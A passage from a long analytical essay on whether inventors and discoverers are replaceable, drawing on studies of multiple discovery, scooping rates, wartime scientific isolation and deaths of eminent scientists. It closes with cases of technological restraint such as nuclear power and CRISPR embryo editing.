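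Some of this effect may reflect whom firms send to meetings. They presumably choose engineers who are already working on the problems to be discussed, so two attendees might have produced similar patents even if they had never spoken. Kang and Bekkers also could not say how much a shared education contributes. They assumed that the engineers had similar training, because most had studied electrical engineering or a related field, and did not compare them with people who had not. 3GPP is also unusual because competitors meet there every two months to solve problems together. Still, if inventors who meet are several times as likely to produce similar patents, it is risky to assume that two similar patents are independent just because they come from rival firms.

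The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for adding powers of whole numbers, are at the other extreme. Takakazu Seki's account of them was published in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both posthumously. Whitty cites two scholars who investigated possible contact between the two mathematical cultures and judged the discoveries independent. The numbers are also too specific for the match to be explained by a loose description. By contrast, Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, who both proved a well-known theorem of modern algebra, were at the same institution during the critical period. Each pair would count as one doublet on a list like Merton's.

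### The myth of the sole inventor

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) makes perhaps the boldest claim for multiple invention, that two or more teams, working independently, invent almost every significant new technology at about the same time. If he is right, patent law has a problem, because it is supposed to reward people for inventions that others in the field could not have made, and there are hardly any of those.

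Lemley gives several reasons to expect this. When consumers suddenly want something, many people try to supply it. When a component becomes cheap, many people can afford to build what they had only imagined. The laws of physics allow only some designs to work, and more and more people know those laws. His best reason is that inventors proceed by small steps. A flash of genius could come at any time, but the thirteenth step is likely to come soon after the twelfth, and everyone who knows about the twelfth can take it.

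Some of his evidence is weaker than these reasons. He relies on Ogburn and Thomas to show that singletons are rare, but their list of 148 multiples cannot show that. He also reports that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But the defendants are only those whom patent holders chose to sue, and a product can fall within a broadly worded patent without being the same invention.

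The steamboat is one of his main cases. He cites a history that names eight inventors, including Robert Fulton, while Gladwell counted five. In the 1780s American states gave patents to different claimants, and the resulting conflicts helped persuade the framers of the Constitution to make patents a federal matter. This is good evidence that the steamboat did not depend on Fulton, but weaker evidence of eight independent inventions, because Fulton patented his boat decades after some of the others and had very likely heard of them.

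The other case is the light bulb. Lemley writes that Edison did not invent it but found a bamboo fibre that made a better filament for the bulb of William Sawyer and Albon Man, who had built on earlier work. John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked this account in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), published on the patent-law site IPWatchdog as a summary of their longer paper. They point out that the 1895 Supreme Court case Lemley cites upheld a decision in Edison's favour and against Sawyer and Man's patent. They add that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours and could not have sold.

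The court case was about how broadly the invention should be described. Sawyer and Man had claimed every carbonised fibrous or textile material as a filament, far more than they had shown to work, and the court thought this too broad. Edison was late to the glass bulb with a glowing strip of carbon in it, but Sawyer and Man did not have a lamp that people would buy, so whether they had already made Edison's invention depends on which of these counts as the invention.

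Lemley replied that his critics had attributed claims to him that he never made, including that Edison and the Wright brothers contributed nothing inventive. In the reply he referred to "sequential improvement". Howells and Katznelson pointed out in *Rebuttal Finale* that the word "sequential" never appeared in his article and that a series of improvements is different from simultaneous invention. IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) notes that another legal scholar, Lea Shaver, took Lemley's side in 2012.

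The critics are right about the counting. Lemley himself describes Edison as improving Sawyer and Man's bulb. If Edison did, he learned from them, and the three inventors are not a multiple. Joseph Swan, whose lamp in England competed with Edison's, is a much better candidate.

Lemley's point about small steps still holds, because an inventor can be replaceable even if nobody else made the same invention independently. If many people know about the twelfth step and want to take the thirteenth, losing any one of them may matter little, even if only one person actually took it. *The Angel is in the Big Picture*, a response to Lemley, distinguishes inventions that several people could easily have reached from those that were a long way off for a single person. That distinction depends on who else was close, and a list of simultaneous inventions is only weak evidence of that.

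### Who gets called a discoverer?

In *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981), the sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued that "discovery" is a status that people award to a piece of work afterwards. He therefore thought that historians were asking the wrong question about cases like these, and that they should study how scientists came to treat something as a discovery, or two pieces of work as the same discovery.

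His best-known example is Mendel. Brannigan argued that Mendel, in the 1860s, was working on an old question about hybrid plants and did not think he had founded a science of heredity. He became its founder in 1900, when Correns and de Vries were competing over who had found the rules first, and crediting Mendel, who had died, helped to settle the dispute. This argument defends Kroeber's strange remark that Mendelian heredity dates from 1900 better than Kroeber did. But Mendel had still counted his peas and found the ratios, however he understood them.

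The example of Priestley and Scheele discovering oxygen has a similar weakness. When Priestley collected the gas in 1774, he took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775 he decided it was air without phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed burning things gave off. His sample was also impure. Saying that he discovered oxygen means describing his work in terms he rejected.

The history of energy shows traces of the same process. Kipnis counted the names that scientists mentioned in 124 articles on heat and related subjects between 1845 and 1872. Joule appears in 74 of them. Colding appears in none before 1862 and in four after that, by which time he had begun campaigning for recognition. He did this largely by disparaging Mayer in an English journal, which he probably chose because some British scientists wanted to raise Joule's standing by lowering Mayer's. Mohr does not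 appear in Kipnis's table. These men might still have found what Kuhn said they found, but anyone counting discoverers in 1860 would have found far fewer than Kuhn did a century later.

Brannigan's argument casts most doubt on high-grade multiples, those credited to many discoverers. A doublet requires only one judgment about whether two things are the same, while a discovery with twelve discoverers requires many, and admirers, patriots and the claimants themselves may have an interest in each. The argument casts little doubt on multiples where the result is a number or a proof that anyone can check.

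### Testing a claimed multiple

One can test a claimed multiple in two steps. The first is to write down what would count as the invention, before looking at who qualifies, in terms as specific as the conclusion one hopes to draw. The second is to work out what each claimant knew at each date, including what he had read, whom he had met, and whether he had seen a sample or heard that somebody had succeeded. Where the records don't show this, his independence is unknown, and it is a mistake to assume it.

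Whether Bell and Gray invented the same thing depends on how the telephone is described. They are a doublet if the invention is a way to send speech along a wire, but not if it is the electromagnetic device behind the first commercial telephones, which Gray's caveat did not describe. The filings of 14 February therefore support the claim that someone else would have had the idea of a telephone, but give little support to the claim that the same product would have gone on sale.

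The rate of exchange between heat and work is a much stronger case of independent discovery. Carnot recorded the figure in notes he wrote before his death in 1832, and they stayed private until 1878, so Mayer and Joule could not have taken it from them. In the book of his that they could have read, Carnot said that engines do not use up heat. Carnot and Mayer therefore found the same quantity independently, at least ten years apart.

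## How long would an invention have waited without its inventor?

An invention's replacement delay is how much later it would have appeared without its first inventor. Bell patented the telephone in 1876. If he had died in 1875 and somebody else had patented it in 1879, its replacement delay would have been three years. Nobody can observe this delay, because the first inventor did exist and other people learned of his work.

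The gaps between discoverers in a list of multiples may be a poor measure of how long a discovery would have waited without its first discoverer. As Simonton saw, they may be short only because news of the first discovery ends the search. If every discovery had a 2.5 per cent chance each year of being made by someone else, and news took a year to spread, every multiple on the list would have a gap of less than a year. But without their first discoverers, half of all discoveries would have waited more than 27 years.

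### Twenty years without a second discoverer

Clancy therefore ignores the gaps and works from how often people get scooped. He imagines a researcher who needs a year to publish an idea and has a 2 to 3 per cent risk of being scooped in that year, roughly what the studies of scooping found. He then supposes that the researcher drops the idea. If the chance p that someone else publishes it stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published it after n years is (1 − p)^n. After 20 years, this is 67 per cent if p is 2 per cent, and 54 per cent if p is 3 per cent.

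| Chance each year that someone else publishes | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Time by which half of such ideas would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 98 per cent | about 690 years |
| 1 per cent | 82 per cent | 69 years |
| 2 per cent | 67 per cent | 34 years |
| 3 per cent | 54 per cent | 23 years |
| 10 per cent | 12 per cent | 7 years |

If these rates are right, an ordinary paper is more likely than not to have no replacement within twenty years. Clancy thinks his figures may overstate the chance of replacement. If a project takes two years and the 2 to 3 per cent rate covers both years, the chance that nobody publishes a replacement within twenty years rises to 74 to 82 per cent.

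Patent data support the same conclusion. Over a later ten-year period, examiners used about 14 per cent of a sample of 1.4 million American patents to reject somebody's application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of such rejections were serious enough to defeat the application, which gives his ceiling of 8 per cent per decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year. At that rate, 85 per cent of patented inventions would have no replacement after twenty years. These figures leave out anyone who looked up the patent and gave up.

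The calculation assumes that the annual chance of discovery stays constant, and small departures from this change the result a great deal. If the chance starts at 2 per cent and rises by one percentage point each year, because related knowledge is accumulating or more people are joining the search, the probability that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years falls from 67 per cent to 8 per cent. If it instead starts at 2 per cent and halves every five years, because the field has moved on to other questions, that probability is 83 per cent, and there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody ever makes the discovery. Clancy does not know which scenario is more realistic, and the answer presumably differs from one idea to another.

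His other assumption, that all ideas have the same chance of being discovered, is certainly false. In Hill and Stein's data on proteins, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Suppose that, of a hundred ideas, twenty have a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year and eighty have a 0.5 per cent chance. The average is 2.4 per cent, close to Clancy's figure. After twenty years, only two or three of the twenty popular ideas would still be undiscovered, compared with about 72 of the other eighty. Using the average rate therefore makes the expected wait too long for the popular ideas and too short for the rest.

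### Discoveries that nobody heard about

We can better estimate the real replacement delay when the first discoverer told nobody or was ignored, because the discovery then didn't lead anyone else to stop looking.

Darwin kept natural selection unpublished for twenty years, and no one else's work pushed him to publish until Wallace's did. That delay counts against Kroeber's confidence that others would have found the idea almost at once. Carnot privately worked out a figure for the conversion between heat and work, and at least ten years passed before Mayer produced his own.

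Mendel's laws took longer to be rediscovered, from 1865 to 1900. A constant yearly chance of rediscovery fits this history badly. If the chance had been 10 per cent, the probability of a wait of at least 35 years would have been only 2.5 per cent, and it would have been even less likely for three people then to rediscover the laws within weeks of each other. The chance seems to have been low for decades and to have risen steeply near the end. In that case, the replacement delay depends heavily on which person is removed. Mendel's absence would have made little difference to biologists in the 1870s, since hardly any of them had noticed his work, and without de Vries the laws would have been rediscovered a few weeks later.

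The electric telegraph also had a long wait, though for practical use rather than for an inventor. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Salvá proposed one in 1804, the German scientist Samuel Thomas von Sömmerring developed one in about 1809, Francis Ronalds developed another in England in 1816, and Morse started afresh in 1832. Another inventor therefore took up the idea every few years, but it was decades before people used a telegraph to send messages across a country, partly because Morse's design needed an electromagnet, which nobody could have made before Ørsted's discovery of 1820.

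These cases are a poor sample. Historians learn of a hidden discovery mainly because someone else made it again and became famous for it. If Carnot had written down something that nobody has thought of since, it might still look like a meaningless jotting. This selection makes delays look shorter than they are. But a gap of 35 years is a better story than a gap of two, and that bias makes delays look longer.

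### When war cut science in two

Wars have blocked scientific news on a much larger scale. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the First World War separated scientists in Britain, France, the United States and their allies from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals, they found that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days from publication to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

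If each side had gone on to make the same discoveries separately, the two bodies of work should have stayed about as similar as before. To test this, Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using latent semantic analysis, which treats two words as related if they tend to occur in similar contexts, so a title containing "manifold" can match one containing "topology". For each paper they found the most similar recent title from its own country and the most similar one from the enemy side. After 1914 similarity to the enemy's papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity at home, and it did not return to its pre-war level until 1930. Papers from neutral countries showed no such fall.

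The share of references going to the enemy's research of the previous five years also fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to research from home, or about 85 per cent of the pre-war share. This relative fall grows when authors cite more work from home, so it is not a simple 85 per cent drop in citations to the other side, though it is often repeated as one. By the same measure, citations to the most important 1 per cent of papers fell by 131 per cent, and a simple drop cannot exceed 100 per cent.

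Scientists kept citing older papers from enemy countries, which suggests that they stopped citing new ones because they did not know about them, not out of spite. Research on weapons cannot explain much of the divergence in titles either, since excluding chemistry, the science most involved in the war, hardly changes the result.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the state of knowledge in 1914 fixed what scientists would do next. It is weaker evidence about whether someone else would have replaced a missing inventor. Similar titles show that people worked on similar topics, not that they made the same discoveries, and reading one another's papers draws scientists to the same topics. The war also cut American biochemists off from all of German biochemistry, including everyone there who might have replaced a missing German biochemist, which is much more drastic than removing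 one inventor.

The effect on output is better evidence of delay. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. If Americans could quickly have worked out what the Germans knew, losing touch with them should have reduced their output much less. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers as for those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 per cent. So even for the most important results, which ought to attract the most rivals, replacements did not come fast enough to make up for the loss. This is compatible with Clancy's arithmetic, since at 10 per cent a year about two-thirds of discoveries would still lack a replacement after four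 years of war.

### Seventy years of separate mathematics

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for longer. In 1936 *Pravda* attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals, and Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost exclusively at home and in Russian. The authorities opened their letters abroad and controlled their travel. Borjas and Doran report in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the two countries' mathematics had grown very different by the 1980s. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

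Individuals appear to account for some of the difference between Soviet and American mathematics. From the 1930s, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did far less work in the school's areas than one would expect from the size of American mathematics. In the 1950s, John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard developed key ideas about manifolds, which are curved spaces that look flat close up. Borjas and Doran write that the research of Milnor's and Bott's students was "never replicated" in the Soviet Union because no similar person there started it.

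But they do not show that the person was the cause. Soviet mathematicians had less money for fields that needed equipment, and a mathematician who had worked at Bell Labs said that statistics was politically dangerous because it involved handling sensitive data. Even where neither money nor politics was a factor, a famous teacher may attract people who would otherwise have done the same work elsewhere in the country.

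When contact resumed around 1990, American mathematicians found Soviet work they had been missing. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor then told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

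Another example in the same article, from outside mathematics, shows a short delay. Soviet rockets found a radiation belt around the earth in 1959, and English translations reported it in 1960 and 1961. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite launched the previous August had discovered it. Borjas and Doran cite this as evidence that Americans did not read translated Soviet work. If they are right, the example also shows a replacement delay of about two years, in a field where both countries were spending heavily to explore the same region of space.

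Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the sudden arrival of seventy years of unfamiliar Soviet mathematics set off a large boom. American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the Soviet émigrés published less than expected, and the émigrés' own papers roughly made up the difference. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may already have reached American mathematicians, or that Americans may already have had them independently. Another possible explanation is that limited journal pages and university posts kept the number of papers from rising, however much new mathematics arrived.

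Clancy proposes a better test, which nobody seems to have carried out. It would count how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that did not reach the West had an American counterpart. With dates for both papers in each pair, the result would be very close to a list of replacement delays.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies?

Scientists' deaths offer evidence closer to the question people usually have in mind, which is about losing one person rather than half of science. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research.

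Azoulay and colleagues compared small areas of research that had lost a star to death with similar areas that had not. Ira Herskowitz, for example, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, was the senior author of 12 papers in his last five years. For each paper, they used an algorithm from the PubMed database to find articles on closely related subjects, and they treated each group of articles as a subfield. They then matched his papers with papers by living stars of about the same age that had appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. They built the comparison subfields around those matches. Across all the stars, this gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The two sets had followed similar trends before the deaths.

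After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers before the death, the increase fully offset the loss within five years.

The newcomers published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the most cited 1 per cent, but no more little-cited papers. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics, but the growth came mainly from papers that did not build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep them out. They think instead that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

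This exposes a third assumption in Clancy's calculation, that a researcher's departure does not change how others behave. If a prominent scientist discourages others from entering her field, the rate at which they scoop her while she is working will understate how quickly they would make her discoveries after she left, and the calculation will overestimate the delay.

But a subfield can recover without anyone making the discoveries that the dead scientist would have made. The newcomers drew on different earlier work and took their subfields in new directions, so the amount of good research seems to have been much easier to replace than its content. The stars had also published an average of 138 papers each, which other researchers could still read. Because the stars died at an average age of 61, the study doesn't show how biology would have developed if they had died at 25.

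### The trunk and the twigs

Clancy concludes that the broad course of scientific and technical knowledge does not depend on particular individuals, though its details do. He thinks the main danger is to ideas whose importance nobody can see until later, because if a scientist gives up on one, it may be a very long time before anyone else takes it up.

The claim about the trunk depends on the 10 per cent yearly chance in the last row of the table, which Clancy assumes for the sake of argument. The assumption is reasonable. Rivals scooped about 8 per cent of the protein structures comparable to those in top journals, and that counts only the last few months of each project, so the yearly chance for such work could well be higher than 10 per cent. But even at 10 per cent, one important discovery in eight would still be missing after twenty years, and half would take about seven years or more.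 The trunk is robust in the sense that it eventually grows back, but the delay could matter a great deal to anyone who needed the discovery in the meantime.

Mendel's laws are an example of the unrecognised ideas that worry Clancy, since few biologists in 1865 thought the question worth pursuing. Potter is less worried because rivals were common on a list that included some unrecognised ideas, but he did not calculate how often those ideas in particular had rivals.

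His categories allow a rough attempt at one. One of the six consists largely of new physical phenomena, such as X-rays, electrical induction and the photovoltaic effect. Nobody can set out to find X-rays before knowing they exist, so these discoveries should have had fewer rivals than safety lamps or stainless steel. Yet Potter found that the rate of multiples varied between categories no more than he would expect by chance. This gives his suggestion some support, though each category is small, and people recognised the importance of X-rays as soon as they heard of them.

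A high rate of multiples is also compatible with long delays, because Potter counted rival inventors who were decades apart. His list, like any other, leaves out nulltons, the possible inventions that no one has made yet, so it misses the delays that are still going on.

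## If inventors are replaceable, does anyone decide?

Suppose that for every inventor, someone else would have made the same invention within a few months. People would still have to pay for the work, turn it into a product and put it to use, and any of them could refuse. So even if no particular inventor was needed, the claim that nobody decides requires a separate argument. Robert Heilbroner and Kevin Kelly give that claim about the best support it has, but neither fully endorses it.

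### One avenue of advance

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology develops in a fixed order. He believed a society has to master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, the steam-mill before the hydroelectric plant, and electricity before nuclear power. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Heilbroner's article with renewing the debate about determinism among historians of technology.

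Simultaneous invention was the first of his three pieces of evidence. If inventors keep arriving at the same thing, he reasoned, then discovery must advance along a definite frontier rather than at random. His second was that technology makes few leaps, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, and his third was that scientists can often predict its general direction decades ahead. He admitted that this evidence fell well short of proof.

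He also gave two reasons for expecting a fixed order. People can't build what they don't understand or what their industries are unable to make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and nobody could have based an industrial economy on steam engines until there was a machine-tool industry.

These are good reasons to believe that technologies develop in a particular order, but they don't show whether anyone will develop them. Heilbroner accordingly limited his claim about the sequence to "those societies that are interested in originating and applying such a technology".

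One of Heilbroner's own examples shows how much this condition matters. Manufacturers in France, and then independently in England, introduced interchangeable parts, making the system a multiple. It failed to take root in either country because governments weren't interested and there was no encouragement from the market. It succeeded in America, which he attributed mainly to government support, high wages and the absence of guild traditions. The system's success therefore depended on what a government chose to back, even though more than one inventor could supply the idea.

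Heilbroner's conclusion was very different from Jacques Ellul's view that technique grows almost without decisive human intervention. He thought technology seemed to drive history in a particular period, when market competition had unleashed technical change and the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On this account, the lack of decision comes from institutions, which people can change.

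### The light bulb in general

Kelly makes a bolder claim, that the broad course of technology is predetermined. He defends it by separating an invention's general form, which he calls the archetype, from its details. He thinks the incandescent light bulb was inevitable, but an oval bulb with a tungsten coil was not. He cites a history of Edison's lamp that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs, whose filaments, wiring and bases all differed.

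This is a sensible answer to the problem of how broadly to describe an invention, because it claims inevitability only for what the inventors had in common. But the claim then doesn't cover most of what people want to decide about a technology, because those decisions are about particulars, such as who may use it, how safe it has to be and what it costs. Kelly accepts that ideas become less inevitable, and "more responsive to human volition", as they become more specific.

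Kelly is less careful with Simonton's statistics. He reports that Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and found that the number of discoverers per discovery followed a Poisson curve. Kelly takes this to mean that who found what was essentially random, so inventors were interchangeable and the inventions were bound to come. But Simonton concluded that the inventions were not bound to come, because the same model leaves many possible discoveries unmade. Kelly uses the model's implication about inventors but omits this one. Nobody can count the missed discoveries, though, so the curve doesn't refute him either.

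Kelly's evidence from prehistory is more original. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical sequences. Adding the Americas, where people made 22 of the same innovations, lowered the correlation to 0.85.

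The catalogue leaves out any innovation that one of the three regions never made. A high correlation is also easy to get over such a long period, since any two regions that start with stone flakes and end with metal will match on most of what comes early and what comes late. The order can match perfectly even if one region is thousands of years behind another. So Kelly has found some support for a fixed sequence, hardly any for a fixed date, and none for the idea that the people in each region had no choice about taking the next step.

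### Ten teams, none of them necessary

Voters decide a landslide election even though no single vote changes the result. Similarly, an invention with several would-be inventors may not depend on any particular one of them, but at least one has to go ahead.

In the earlier example, ten teams each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem within ten years. If one team gives up, the chance that somebody solves it falls from 97 to 96 per cent. If eight give up, it falls to 51 per cent, and if all ten do, it falls to zero. Any one team's withdrawal would therefore make little difference. But the ten individual effects add up to only about 12 percentage points, while the teams together account for all 97, so measuring the importance of choice by removing one person at a time misses most of it.

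The calculation assumes that when one team stops, the others carry on as before. Some might instead work harder once the field is less crowded, much as outsiders moved into the subfields of eminent biologists who had died. Others might wonder whether they should stop too.

A defender of the argument can reply that ten rival teams have no occasion to decide anything together, and may not even know of each other. This is often true, and it may be the best reason for thinking that nobody decides. But multiple discoveries are poor evidence that people can't coordinate, because a list of simultaneous inventions shows that several people went ahead and usually doesn't show whether anyone tried to get them to stop.

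### When everyone chooses the same thing

Rivals may also converge because of decisions they share, or that someone else made for them. Bell and Gray both took up the multiple-message telegraph because of what Western Union would pay for it. If Western Union had decided differently, they might have worked on different problems.

Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who in 1952 counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan asked how inventions could arrive in such groups if each were without a cause. Heilbroner took the clustering as a sign of a determinate sequence. But these inventions are grouped by purpose, which suggests that people's purposes did much to produce the clusters. Governments, for example, had paid people to find ways of making uranium explode.

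Conditional inevitability leaves open whether the conditions have to be met. Kelly thinks a discovery needs funds, along with suitable beliefs, expectations and know-how. He answers that new technologies fuel these as well. He is partly right, since a promising machine attracts money, but a board or a parliament still has to approve the spending.

Research on cooling the planet shows how quickly shared choices can change. Scientists had proposed geoengineering in the 1970s, but for decades climate researchers treated it as close to taboo. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on using aerosols to reduce global warming. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that within two years the number of papers on the topic had grown more than twentyfold. This may have happened partly because a respected scientist had made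 the topic acceptable, but someone who looked only at the later papers would see many researchers taking up the same idea at once and might well conclude that its time had come. Growing alarm about the climate probably contributed too, and somebody else might have broken the taboo a few years later.

Believing that an invention is inevitable can also help make it a multiple. Kelly says that every inventor he has known was rushing to get an idea out before somebody else did, and takes this as a sign that they privately accept inevitability. But these inventors may be wrong about their rivals, just as structural biologists overestimate their chance of being scooped. If inventors all hurry because they think their rivals are about to finish, more of them will finish close together.

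### From an idea to a thing in use

The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that, roughly, tens of thousands of people may think of a possible invention, but fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to make it. About one in ten of those work out the details, and one in ten of those get it to work for long. Usually only one person gets it adopted. Kelly's version starts with as many as 10,000 people who have the idea and narrows to ten working devices and one adopted invention. He concludes that somebody was 100 per cent likely to make a light bulb catch on, but that the chance of it being Edison was only one in 10,000.

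The 100 per cent figure does not follow from the numbers. If 10,000 people each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of getting an invention adopted, the chance that they all fail is about 37 per cent, the same as the share of apples left in Price's orchard. One level up, where the pyramid has ten working devices, the chance of getting none is about one in 22,000. On these figures, a working bulb was close to certain, but the chance that one would be adopted was only about 63 per cent. The true chance was probably higher, because some of the other inventors may have failed only because Edison got there first.

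The argument from multiples is weakest here, because nearly all the evidence that inventors are replaceable concerns the early stages of invention, when many people have the same idea. The decisions that matter most to everyone else come later, when few people are left and one person's refusal has more effect.

During the Second World War, six teams working in isolation derived the same formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself, according to Kelly, who draws on the physicist Spencer Weart. Three of the teams were in the United States, and there was one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Four treated the formula as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two made a bomb. Kelly thinks the formula was inevitable but what each country did with it was not.

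The transistor is a similar case. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of Kelly's chapter, describes how physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented one at about the same time as Bell Labs. France was spending its science money on nuclear power rather than its telephone system, so Westinghouse saw no home market and closed the laboratory. The United States decided to modernise its telephones and invest heavily in semiconductors, and there the same invention led to an industry.

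### How free is the choice?

Several positions lie between strict determinism and free choice. Heilbroner borrowed the phrase "soft determinism" from William James to describe his view of how machines affect society. He thought they strongly influence how people organise work but leave politics fairly open. He was confident that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but couldn't say whether it would bring capitalism or communism.

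The pressure to adopt a technology also varies. A firm that refuses a cheaper process may go out of business, and a state that refuses a better weapon may lose a war. Under strong competition, a technology can spread even if most of its adopters would prefer that nobody had it. They still decide, but they have little freedom to refuse. Those who refuse a technology lose much less when it gives no advantage over rivals or when its benefits go mostly to other people.

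This gives defenders of inevitability a better argument than multiples do. If that argument is right, restraint should be common for technologies that give their users little advantage, and rare or dishonest for those that give a lot. The Soviet Union's secret research on biological weapons fits the second part of this prediction. Korzekwa says it is the best example he can think of to show that governments will do things widely seen as unethical if they expect to get away with it.

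### Technologies that people left alone

If nobody decides, people should almost never hold back from a technology that they know how to develop and have good reason to want. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. This excludes technologies that people dropped because they didn't work well enough. Early electric cars, for example, may have lost to petrol simply because their batteries were poor.

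Korzekwa's article draws on three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year in benefits, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year | climate scientists and activists opposed research on it |
| Nuclear power | in some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | bans, as in Italy, and costly regulation, as in the United States |
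| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | vaccines perhaps more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives | medical ethics, which review boards enforced |

Nuclear power is the most useful of these for judging whether anyone decides, because countries treated the same technology so differently. Italy banned it, France built many plants, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. The physics was the same in all three countries, so it can't explain the difference. But no country's refusal stopped nuclear power from existing, and the countries that refused it could still get electricity in other ways.

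Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt these cases is that it is unclear who was tempted. Earlier vaccines would have benefited society as a whole, but they might not have increased Pfizer's sales. A cooler planet would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them for it. He can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was small, the cases fit the view that people refuse only what they can't profit from.

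Others have compiled longer lists. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also includes genetically modified organisms and fracking in some countries, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Maas, who works on AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much further analysis. According to Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), many people thought that technologies later delayed or abandoned were inevitable, so a widespread feeling of inevitability has been wrong before.

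But these lists, like the early lists of multiples, have no denominator. To show how often restraint happens, someone would also have to count the technologies that people wanted to restrain and failed to.

### The edited twins

Gene editing involved both a multiple discovery and a decision not to use it. In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that a bacterial system called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Virginijus Šikšnys's team in Lithuania had submitted similar results to a journal that April, and published them in September. So CRISPR would have arrived at about the same time if only one of the teams had worked on it.

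By 2015 researchers in China had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not develop to birth. In December of that year, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Any changes would pass to the child's descendants. Many laboratories and fertility clinics had most of the skills needed to start such a pregnancy, and CRISPR was cheap.

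In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Anyone who thinks that somebody will always do what is possible can point to He Jiankui. The summit's declaration was not legally binding, and one person ignored it within three years. That was enough for restraint to fail, if the aim was that no edited child should ever be born.

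But everyone else's decisions seem to have mattered too. At least two teams had discovered the tool and many people could have used it in this way, but only one man's group did. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he too wanted to implant edited embryos, but that he would seek official approval first, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. Rebrikov was ready to act, as a replacement must be, but he was waiting for permission.

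However, the temptation to edit embryos was fairly weak. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few of them need gene editing, which could also cause unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. The case shows that scientists and governments can hold back a technology when its users stand to gain little and may go to prison. They may not be able to do the same with a technology that would make its owner rich.

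### Does restraint only delay?

A defender of inevitability can accept all these cases and reply that they are only delays. Some restraints were meant only as delays. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year, the work went ahead under safety rules, which American authorities later relaxed. Britain's ban on exporting machinery, which Barnett and colleagues cite, was meant to last but didn't.

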